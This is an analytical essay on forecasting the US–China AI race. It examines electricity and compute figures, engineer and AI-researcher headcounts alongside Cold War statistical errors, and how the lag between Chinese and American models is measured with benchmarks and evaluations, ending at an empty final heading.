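Capacity figures exaggerate China's lead in electricity, much as tonnage exaggerated Soviet steel. Nearly 60 percent of the capacity that China added in 2025 was solar panels, which produce about an eighth of their rated power on average. China added ten times as much capacity as America, but its electricity use grew by only five times as much. The American capacity figures include batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

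Electricity isn't holding China back at present. Based on estimates for Huawei's Horinger data centre, each H100-equivalent of Ascend chips needs at most about 3.5 kilowatts. Huawei's entire 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents would need about 3 gigawatts, or 27 billion kilowatt-hours a year. China's electricity use grows by that much in about three weeks.

America has plenty of chips but less spare power. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 would need about 12 gigawatts at roughly 2 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling. America's average electricity use grew by about 11 gigawatts in 2025. Many of the chips will go abroad, but power is still short. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his problem was no longer a lack of chips but a lack of finished buildings with power to plug them into.

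American companies can get around part of this shortage. Some run gas turbines on site while they wait for a grid connection. Grids have to meet peak demand, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated that the American grid could supply about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut back for 0.25 percent of the year.

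If these measures fell short and a quarter of Nvidia's chips sat idle for a year, Nvidia's lead over Huawei in yearly compute would fall from 25 to 1 to about 19 to 1. The same delay would matter much more in 2030 if Chinese chip output had grown fast by then. If Washington also let Chinese firms rent American chips, American compute would be only three times China's, according to the Rhodium Group's scenarios. Electricity could therefore decide the race only after China had enough chips to use its surplus power. Until then, cheap power mostly helps Chinese companies run less energy-efficient chips.

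### Data centres and the targets for 2030

American companies are spending far more on data centres and chips than Chinese ones. JPMorganChase reports an estimate that American companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. In its 2026–30 plan for the information and communications industry, published in September 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology expects telecoms companies and larger internet companies to invest 3.8 trillion yuan, or about $560 billion, in information infrastructure over the whole five years. The two figures don't cover the same things, but the difference is too large for that to explain.

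China is still building quickly. It had 10.85 million standard server racks in June 2025 (Gu 2025, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*) and 13.73 million at the end of the year, according to the National Data Administration. A standard rack is a unit of 2.5 kilowatts, so the later total is about 34 gigawatts. Chinese data centres don't use all their capacity. In mid-2024 their racks had a capacity of about 21 gigawatts, but the data centres consumed an average of about 12 gigawatts over the year, including cooling. In 2023 the government ordered closer scrutiny of new projects in regions where less than half the existing rack space was in use.

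That order appears in MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which also set a target for China to have more than 300 exaflops of computing power by 2025, with 35 percent of it, or 105 exaflops, suited to AI. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) The official figure for AI computing at the end of 2025 was 1,590 exaflops, about 15 times the target.

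Most of that apparent success probably comes from a change of unit. The 1,590 exaflops are 16-bit calculations. The 2023 plan doesn't state a precision, but it equates one exaflop with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Each of those can do about 0.1 exaflops at 64 bits, or roughly 0.2 at 32 bits, so the target seems to have been in 32-bit calculations. An H100 does almost 15 times as many 16-bit calculations a second as 32-bit ones. If every chip in China had that ratio, the country would have met its target almost exactly. Huawei's chips lose less speed at 32 bits, so China probably did beat the target, but by much less than a factor of 15.

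MIIT's target is for China to have 9,800 exaflops of intelligent computing capacity by the end of 2030, about six times the 2025 total. Capacity had reached 2,592 exaflops by the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). Meeting the target requires growth of only about 37 percent a year. That means adding the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s a year on average, roughly twice what Huawei will produce in 2026.

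The computing target therefore looks achievable and may be cautious, as the targets for wind, solar and electric cars were. But the 70 percent target for chips failed partly because it depended on machines that China could not buy or make, and the computing target depends on some of the same machines. Even if China meets it, the country's total AI computing power in 2030 will equal about 10 million H100s, less than half of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026.

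## Counting engineers and AI researchers

Forecasters count each side's engineers and researchers because chips and power stations only help a country that has people who can build AI systems with them. American leaders warned in the 1950s that the Soviet Union was training far more engineers than the United States, and around 2005 they gave the same warning about China. Both times, they compared groups that weren't equivalent.

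### Two to three times as many graduates

In the 1950s Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, both Russian émigrés, wrote long studies of Soviet technical education. The CIA secretly funded the centres where they worked. DeWitt's tables appeared to show that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many scientists and engineers each year as the United States. *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser 2012) traces what happened to that ratio.

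DeWitt and Korol had both warned against comparing Soviet and American education figures. The two countries' degrees did not correspond, and standards at some Soviet institutes were doubtful. Many Soviet students took correspondence courses, mailing their homework to overworked instructors without ever using a laboratory. DeWitt added a long appendix on the pitfalls of Soviet education statistics, and Korol refused to print the two sets of figures side by side.

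Newspapers and officials repeated the ratio without the warnings. *Time*'s Foreign News section applied it to engineers alone. After Sputnik's launch, the physicist Hans Bethe used the ratio in radio talks, although his handwritten notes show he didn't know where it came from.

Kaiser went back to DeWitt's tables and found that they support a Soviet lead of "two to three times" only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, without science and mathematics. Dropping agriculture and health and including science and mathematics shrinks the Soviet lead to a tenth of its size. In physics, the field that most worried Americans, the United States led two to one. These figures were in the same published books as the alarming ones.

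Between 1950 and 1974, the number of Soviet physicists and mathematicians grew fast, at nearly the same rate as in America. A forecaster could correctly have said that Soviet science was growing quickly, but the claim that it was already far ahead was wrong.

The supposed gap helped push the National Defense Education Act through Congress in 1958. The act paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when American universities awarded only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. Physics doctorates rose until 1971, then fell by 47 percent by 1980 as the government cut spending on defence and education. At one point in 1971, the profession's placement service had 1,053 physicists competing for 53 jobs. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, later reviewed decades of forecasts of the supply of and demand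 for scientists and concluded that nobody had produced accurate ones.

### 600,000 engineers a year

In July 2005 Fortune magazine's cover showed a muscular China bullying a scrawny Uncle Sam on a beach. The article said China had produced 600,000 engineers in 2004, India 350,000 and the United States 70,000. According to The Vindicator's *Don't believe stats on foreign engineers*, the numbers gained credibility that October, when they appeared in a press release for a report by a committee of the National Academies, America's leading scientific bodies.

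Gary Gereffi, Vivek Wadhwa and colleagues at Duke University tried to find out which degrees the numbers included. They contacted more than 200 universities in China and 100 in India, then turned to ministries and industry bodies. According to *Where the Engineers Are*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Chinese provinces did not use a common definition of an engineer when they reported to the education ministry, so a motor mechanic could be counted as one. Nearly half of the reported Chinese degrees were for "short-cycle" courses of two or three years. The American figure covered only accredited four-year degrees, as *Framing the Engineering Outsourcing Debate* explains, and left out computer science and information technology.

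The table uses the team's recount for 2004, as Inside Higher Ed reported it.

| What is counted | China | United States | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, according to the press | 600,000 | 70,000 | China, 8.6 to 1 |
| All degrees in engineering and computing | 644,106 | 222,335 | China, 2.9 to 1 |
| Four-year degrees only | about 351,000 | 137,437 | China, 2.6 to 1 |
| All degrees per million people | 497 | 758 | United States, 1.5 to 1 |

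When the Duke team counted both countries' short courses and computing degrees, the American total tripled, while the Chinese total hardly changed.

The team also looked at quality. Chinese engineering enrolment had risen by more than 140 percent in five years, while the number of teachers and staff at technical schools had fallen by 24 percent. Companies in China told the researchers they were comfortable hiring from only 10 to 15 universities. In a survey of 58 American firms that sent engineering work abroad, 54 percent thought China had enough well-qualified young engineers, fewer than thought so of the United States or India. According to Wadhwa in *Engineering Gap?*, the National Academies made a small revision to their report.

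The recount was right about the size of the gap, but the forecast that came with it underestimated China's growth. Because Beijing had announced in 2006 that it would slow the growth of enrolment, the Duke team expected the number of Chinese engineering graduates to level off and perhaps decline. In 2020 China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering and the United States about 500,000, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Washington Post article. These figures cover more subjects than the Duke table, but that can't explain an almost fivefold rise in China's total.

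### What the AI talent trackers count

Few science graduates ever work on AI, so most analysts instead count researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a yearly AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed, recorded where these researchers took their first degrees and where they worked, and treated them as roughly the top 20 percent of the field. That label is based on the acceptance rate for papers, which doesn't show how the researchers compare with others in the field. The group also grows with the conference, which accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025.

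Two studies have continued the series. In March 2026 The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. In September Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published a larger study, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that they traced the careers of 10,280 of the 25,677 authors, using profiles that researchers fill in themselves on the conference's submission site.

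| Percent of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, The Economist | 2025, Ma and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29 | 47 | 51 | 57 |
| Working in China | 11 | 28 | 37 | 41 |
| Working in the United States | 59 | 42 | 32 | 34 |

Both studies of 2025 put China ahead, but their estimates of its share of researchers' first degrees differ by six percentage points. Ma and Yang had full career histories for only 40 percent of authors, and if researchers in China complete their profiles more often than others do, the study overstates China's share. The Economist's sample is smaller but random, so it is the safer guide to the level of that share.

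The starting point is uncertain too. Ma and Yang put the American share of top AI talent in 2022 at 46.4 percent and the Chinese share at 27.1 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. By their figures, the American share has since fallen by 12 points. If it started at MacroPolo's estimate of 42 percent, it has fallen by only 8.

A country's share of researchers can also fall while its number of researchers grows. NeurIPS accepted 2.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number of authors working in America rose by about 60 percent even on Ma and Yang's figures, while the number working in China more than tripled.

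The same conference has different leaders depending on how an analyst counts. The first three rows of this table use Ma and Yang's shares, and the third assumes that the authors they traced are typical of all 25,677.

| What is counted | China | United States | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors by country of first degree, 2025 | 57 percent | 13 percent | China, 4.4 to 1 |
| Authors by country of work, 2025 | 41 percent | 34 percent | China, 1.2 to 1 |
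| Authors by country of work, per million people, 2025 | about 7 | about 26 | United States, 3.5 to 1 |
| The most elite 2 percent or so, by country of work, 2022 | well behind | far ahead | United States |

Much of the difference between the top two rows comes from authors who earned their first degree in China and work at American institutions. The Economist found that they were about 35 percent of the authors there, as large a share as those with a first degree from America. They make up roughly 12 percent of all the authors, and they count toward China's total by origin but toward America's by workplace.

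Counting researchers by where they work is better for forecasting what each country can build, because researchers contribute mostly to the laboratory that employs them. Counting them by origin helps estimate how much America would lose if its researchers from other countries left.

Conference counts also leave out researchers who don't publish. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to be promoted and that Chinese companies tend to publish their models, while many of America's best researchers work in secretive laboratories. In 2022 Google employed more of the tracked researchers than any other institution, but in 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua University ranked first and second. Google may have lost ground in research, or its staff may be publishing less.

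Staff lists can fill some of this gap, though they have their own problems. The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. But the 483 included marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers may well be higher. According to a leaked list of the first members of Meta's "superintelligence lab", half came from China.

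Broader counts make China's lead look larger. Digital Science, a data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, but 47 percent of China's researchers are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. If that Western share holds for the United States, China has about 2.8 times as many researchers when students are excluded, down from 3.6 times.

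Some figures in circulation are much worse. A website called *The Global AI Talent Tracker* presents itself as version 3.0 of MacroPolo's work and reports that only 11 percent of top researchers with Chinese degrees stay in China, while 72 percent work in the United States. The studies by The Economist and by Ma and Yang both found that more than two-thirds stay. The site also says it identified all the authors at three conferences, which accepted 9,087 papers between them, but it found only 4,622 people. NeurIPS alone had more than 25,000 authors in 2025.

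### Trained, kept and returned

A country's share of working researchers depends mainly on how many it trains and how many of those stay. According to 凤凰网, 69 percent of the 2025 authors with a first degree from China work there, up from 57 percent in 2022. Multiplying the share trained by the share who stay gives:

2022: 0.46 × 0.57 = 26 percent of all authors

2025: 0.57 × 0.69 = 39 percent of all authors

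Either change alone would have raised China's share to about 32 percent, so training and staying contributed about equally. American visa policy can affect how many stay but has little effect on how many China trains.

The calculation also shows how few researchers China attracts from elsewhere. Ma and Yang put 41 percent of the authors in China, and 39 percent of all authors both work there and took their first degree there. So only one or two in every hundred authors took a first degree in another country and moved to China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had made the opposite journey. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants to attract more.

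Most Chinese AI researchers already established in America have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up the 100 people in the 2019 MacroPolo sample who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. On average, less than 2 percent of the group moved to Chinese institutions each year, during a period of visa delays, prosecutions and a pandemic.

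A small outflow can still matter. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. He counts the same in a headcount as a doctoral student with one paper.

Newer graduates have returned to China more often than the group of 2019. The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had gone back to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. This doesn't contradict Sheehan and Zhuang, who followed one established group in one country, while The Economist compared successive groups from many countries. *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that nine in ten Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in America through 2018 stayed at least five years. Forecasters who apply that rate to students finishing now will probably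 overestimate how many stay.

Returns are rising in other sciences too. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026) counts 31 scientists who returned to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, with more than half of the total coming from the United States. Press coverage tends to list individuals, as in the South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026). Such lists can't show whether departures are common, because they don't include the people who stayed.

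The same problem affects the best-known evidence about DeepSeek. In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart published a Hoover Institution study of the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers. The study found that 70.3 percent of those who had worked or studied in more than one country had ended up in China. The sample included only people who had written papers for a company in China, so most of them were bound to be there, and the figure doesn't measure how often Chinese researchers abroad return.

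The finding about home-grown talent is more useful. Of the 271 authors with traceable careers, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The careers of the other 85 are unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent. Even 41 percent would mean that a leading AI company can draw much of its staff from people who never trained in the West. Foreign experience still mattered to some degree. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had worked solely in China, and the 80 authors with an American affiliation had the most citations on average.

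American visa policy now helps China compete for engineers and researchers. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China. Chinese AI companies are giving engineers shares to keep them.

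The Economist calculated that if the trend of the past decade continues, researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028. A trend is a reasonable guide over three years, but this one depends partly on American rules that a government could reverse. China's stay rate also has limited room to rise. Even if every author with a Chinese first degree had stayed in 2025, China's share would have been about 58 percent.

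### When AI does part of the research

Headcounts predict research output well only if people are the main thing research needs. AI systems now do a growing share of the work at leading laboratories, and those systems run on compute, of which America has far more than China. A simple formula, similar to the one for economic growth, shows how much this matters:

America's research output ÷ China's = (ratio of researchers)¹⁻ʷ × (ratio of compute)ʷ

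Here *w* is the percentage by which research output rises when compute rises by 1 percent. The table assumes America has seven times as much compute as China, as in the Rhodium Group's 2027 scenario in which Washington bargains with Beijing. A result above 1 means America produces more research.

| Weight of compute (*w*) | With 2025 headcounts (34 to 41) | With two researchers in China for each one in America |
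|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 1.57 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 1.87 |

Compute offsets China's present lead in researchers once its weight, *w*, reaches about 0.09, and would offset a two-to-one lead at about 0.26. Nobody has measured *w* for AI research, and the formula treats all researchers as equal and leaves out the compute that companies use to serve customers. But it shows why two forecasters with the same headcounts can reach opposite conclusions if they assume different values of *w*. As AI takes over more of the work, *w* should rise and headcounts should become a weaker predictor.

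The talent studies themselves are a small piece of evidence that this is happening. The 2019 sample covered 675 researchers. In 2026 Ma and Yang, a team of two, covered 10,280, about fifteen times as many. They used AI coding tools to process the data and had people check the results. The profiles on the submission site also made their work easier, so AI accounts for only part of the increase. Still, judging by the number of authors, the later project would have looked tiny.

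Automation could also raise the value of a few people. If AI systems write the code and run the experiments, progress depends more on the people who choose which experiments to run. Between the two editions of the Hoover study, DeepSeek's pool of authors grew from 223 to 356, but the core group of 31 stayed the same size. Losing that group would probably hurt the company more than losing a hundred of the others, but a national headcount gives every researcher equal weight.

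The largest uncertainty is about students, who make up nearly half of China's active AI researchers and most of whom will do their main work in the 2030s. Forecasters who expect their numbers to put China ahead are assuming that laboratories will still need as many junior researchers by then, much as American universities in the 1960s assumed lasting demand for physicists.

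## Forecasting the gap between American and Chinese AI models

Chips and researchers matter to an AI race because of the models they produce. Forecasts about models are the quickest to score, because companies release new ones every few weeks and outsiders can test them within days. Since 2017, American forecasters have made two opposite errors. Many expected China to take the lead soon until about 2021, and many thought it was years behind in 2023 and 2024.

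### From "soon ahead" to "years behind"

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to match the world's most advanced AI by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, predicted that China would catch up with America by 2020 and be "better than us" by 2025. He used the plan's dates and so treated it as a rough forecast, as Allen Dulles had treated a Soviet industrial plan in 1959. The plan's financial goal was modest by comparison. According to Obsolete, it called for an AI industry worth about $190 billion in 2030, less than the $224 billion one market forecaster expects for America alone that year.

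Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor who once ran Google's Chinese business, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that the great discoveries in AI had been made and that the advantage would pass to countries with more data and more driven entrepreneurs. He rated the two countries equal in internet services and expected China to lead by 60 to 40 within five years. He also expected America's 90 to 10 lead in self-driving cars and robots to disappear. There is no agreed way to measure such shares, but his premise failed because American laboratories made another great discovery within five years, with large language models. Lee had warned that a breakthrough of that size could upset his forecast.

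In 2019 Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, made a narrower forecast that China would pass America in the most-cited tenth of AI papers in 2020. They were right, and by 2021 China was well ahead, but paper counts were little help in forecasting who would build the best models.

In 2023 opinion swung the other way. In June, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding wrote in Foreign Affairs that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. They pointed to censorship, weak original research and American chip controls. In May 2024 Schmidt, who had expected China to be nearly ahead by then, also put the American lead at two or three years.

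The forecasters identified real obstacles but underestimated how far Beijing and the companies could work around them. Draft Chinese rules of April 2023 would have made developers responsible for the accuracy of everything a chatbot wrote. The final rules, three months later, were softer and exempted models that companies had not offered to the public. The American chip controls of October 2022 also left a gap. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to comply with them and sold it to China until Washington tightened the controls in October 2023.

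| Forecast | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2017 | China level by 2020 and ahead by 2025 | Wrong on both dates |
| Lee, 2018 | China ahead in internet AI by 2023 | No agreed measure, but wrong for language models |
| Cady and Etzioni, 2019 | China ahead in the most-cited tenth of papers by 2020 | Right, or nearly so |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | China could lead within a decade if trends continued | Open until 2031 |
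| Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023 | China at least two or three years behind | Too long: at most 14 months on Epoch AI's index |
| Schmidt, 2024 | China two or three years behind | Too long, for the same reason |

Schmidt chaired the commission in the fourth row, whose report urged Washington to spend far more on AI.

In November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1, the pseudonymous writer Gwern relayed a forecast that the physicist Steve Hsu had heard in Shanghai and Beijing. According to the comment, which Obsolete reprinted, nobody there was racing, because people assumed that China could catch up a few years after any important breakthrough. They were right that China could follow, but it took only months.

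### DeepSeek as a surprise

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek published R1, which reasoned about as well, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts that many people called the episode a Sputnik moment and were most alarmed by a reported training cost of about $6 million.

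That figure came from a paper DeepSeek had published in December about V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated in the paper that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Newspapers left out that qualification, much as they had left out the warnings attached to Soviet engineering degrees.

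Specialists had other clues. A Chinese model had passed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in May 2024, and DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 online that November. But they could not have known how fast DeepSeek would close the gap in reasoning. Chinese models took 14 months to pass GPT-4 and about four to match the preview of OpenAI's o1. R1 didn't put China ahead, however. Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023.

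### How to measure a lag

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag American ones with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far, finds when the best American score was last at or below that level, and counts the time since then. Scores within one point count as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months.

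Small differences in score can greatly change the estimated lag. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8, so Qwen3-Max was about five months behind. If Qwen3-Max had scored 1.5 points higher, it would have matched o3, and its lag would have been measured from GPT-5's release in August, making it less than two months. Epoch AI's margin of error for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2.

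The lag also depends on how fast the leader is moving:

lag in months = gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains per month

A short lag in months can go with a large difference in ability, because the lag depends on how fast the frontier is advancing. An eight-point gap is an eight-month lag if the frontier gains one point a month, roughly its pace between April and November 2025, but only a four-month lag if it gains two. Most leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by eight points and four months.

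The choice of tests matters at least as much. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing any results.

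| Percent of tasks solved | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions, average | 96 | 98 | 2 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 90 | 96 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 74 | 81 | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46 | 79 | 33 |
| PortBench, translating programs | 44 | 78 | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking puzzles | 32 | 71 | 39 |

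The mathematics tests do not show the gap because both models score close to full marks. The developers had not seen the problems in ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, so they could not have trained a model on the answers.

CAISI combines such tests by estimating an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task. A model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93 percent chance.

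Press reports often give the gap as a percentage of benchmark scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. Such gaps shrink as models approach full marks, even if the weaker model is not catching up on harder work. Small changes in test procedure can also shift scores by as much as these gaps. CAISI found that the Chinese company Z.ai's recommended instructions for mathematics questions raised its model's scores by 5 to 10 percent.

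Developers everywhere choose flattering test conditions. SPAR (2026), a research programme, compared 194 company-reported scores with independent results for the same models and found that the companies' scores averaged five percentage points higher. American and Chinese companies did not differ significantly in this respect. The measured gap between the two countries' models varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

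Finally, an analyst has to decide which American models count. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so counting from the announcement adds almost four months to any lag behind it. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on a test of building software attacks. Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, scored 38 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, so including the restricted model widens the gap from 17 percentage points to 36.

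### The figures for 2026

CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, and as good at hacking as a model that was four months old. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had ranked the model's coding ability between those of two versions of Claude, the newer of which was less than three weeks old. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

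Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 looked even closer to the American frontier in July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it ranked first for building web pages on Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for text. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that Sol was a week old, while arguing against taking the tie at face value. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated K3 significantly below the newest American models at hacking. Votes on short answers reward style and general competence, and success on long technical tasks is much harder to fake.

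| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, 2023–25 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | 8 months |
| Best open-weight and closed models, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 (CAISI) | 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, by votes on text answers | about a week |

In September, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Four to eight months is a fair range for 2026, and it includes the earlier average of seven months.

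By November, coverage of Chinese AI had become more pessimistic. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described developers under pressure from the American government and American rivals, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. Tang Jie of Z.ai had said earlier in the year that the gap might actually be widening. These are forecasts rather than measurements of a wider gap, and the scores that would test them will arrive in 2027.

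### Why a tenth of the compute did not mean a tenth of the progress

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai, two leading Chinese developers, together. A tenfold handicap sounds crippling, but the frontier moves so fast that it amounts to less than a year. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods make each unit go three times as far, both close to recent trends. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year, and:

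lag in years = ln(compute ratio ÷ follower's efficiency advantage) ÷ ln(13.5)

| Follower's efficiency advantage | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with a twenty-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 15 months |
| 2 times | 7 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 6 months | 10 months |

A tenfold gap and a twofold advantage give the seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured, which shows that the follower needs only a modest advantage. Other combinations would give the same lag, so the match doesn't prove the explanation.

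One possible source of that advantage is scarcity, which pushes Chinese developers to save compute. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee in April 2026, described how they store a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it takes less compute to run. But American companies can adopt any method that works, and if both sides make the same saving, the ratio doesn't change.

Learning from others' work helps the follower more than the leader. Developers spend most of their compute on experiments, and a company that already knows an idea works can skip many of the failed ones. After o1 appeared, several companies built reasoning models within months. This kind of lag can't shrink to zero, because even a developer who understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

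The largest advantage probably comes from distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute needed severalfold, but less than tenfold. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of text, mostly shorter than a word) are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a smaller case. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples.

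People disagree about how much distillation explains the narrowing of the gap. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers replied that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. China's Commerce Ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models, though it also calls the practice common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The official was defending a policy, and the developers were defending their reputations. The Shanghai paper shows only that some distillation took place.

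DeepSeek also benefited from concentrating its resources. National totals matter little to a company that can gather enough chips for one training run, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, far less than 1 percent of the compute in China. Because it published the weights, other companies could bear much of the cost of serving users. The Soviet Union had likewise concentrated its resources, outspending America on defence and space from a much smaller economy.

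### What could widen the gap

Washington's November rule on rented chips directly targets the compute ratio. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A longer interval lengthens the average lag even if each new model is as good as before, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release:

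average lag = lag on release day + half the interval between releases

If a Chinese company's model is four months behind on release day, the average lag is seven months when the company releases a model every six months and ten months when it releases one a year. These averages hold only if no other Chinese company releases a better model in between. Several usually do, so less frequent releases by one company should increase the average lag by less than these figures imply, unless all the companies slow down together.

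They may, because the same chip rule and American companies' defences against distillation affect all of them. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in November 2026. It missed the date partly because those defences had improved, one person told Reuters, and the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. American companies can also keep their strongest models from the public, which leaves less to copy.

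Efficiency and published research are harder to take away than distillation and rented chips. Three days before the report of its delay, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, performs like models three or four times that size. Chinese developers also publish a great deal and learn from one another. A forecaster who assumes they will lose distillation and rented chips should therefore expect them to recover part of the loss in other ways, as the CIA learned with Soviet oil. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Since the November rule, a lag of six to twelve months at the end of 2027 seems more likely than a lag of four months.

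### Old errors in a new field

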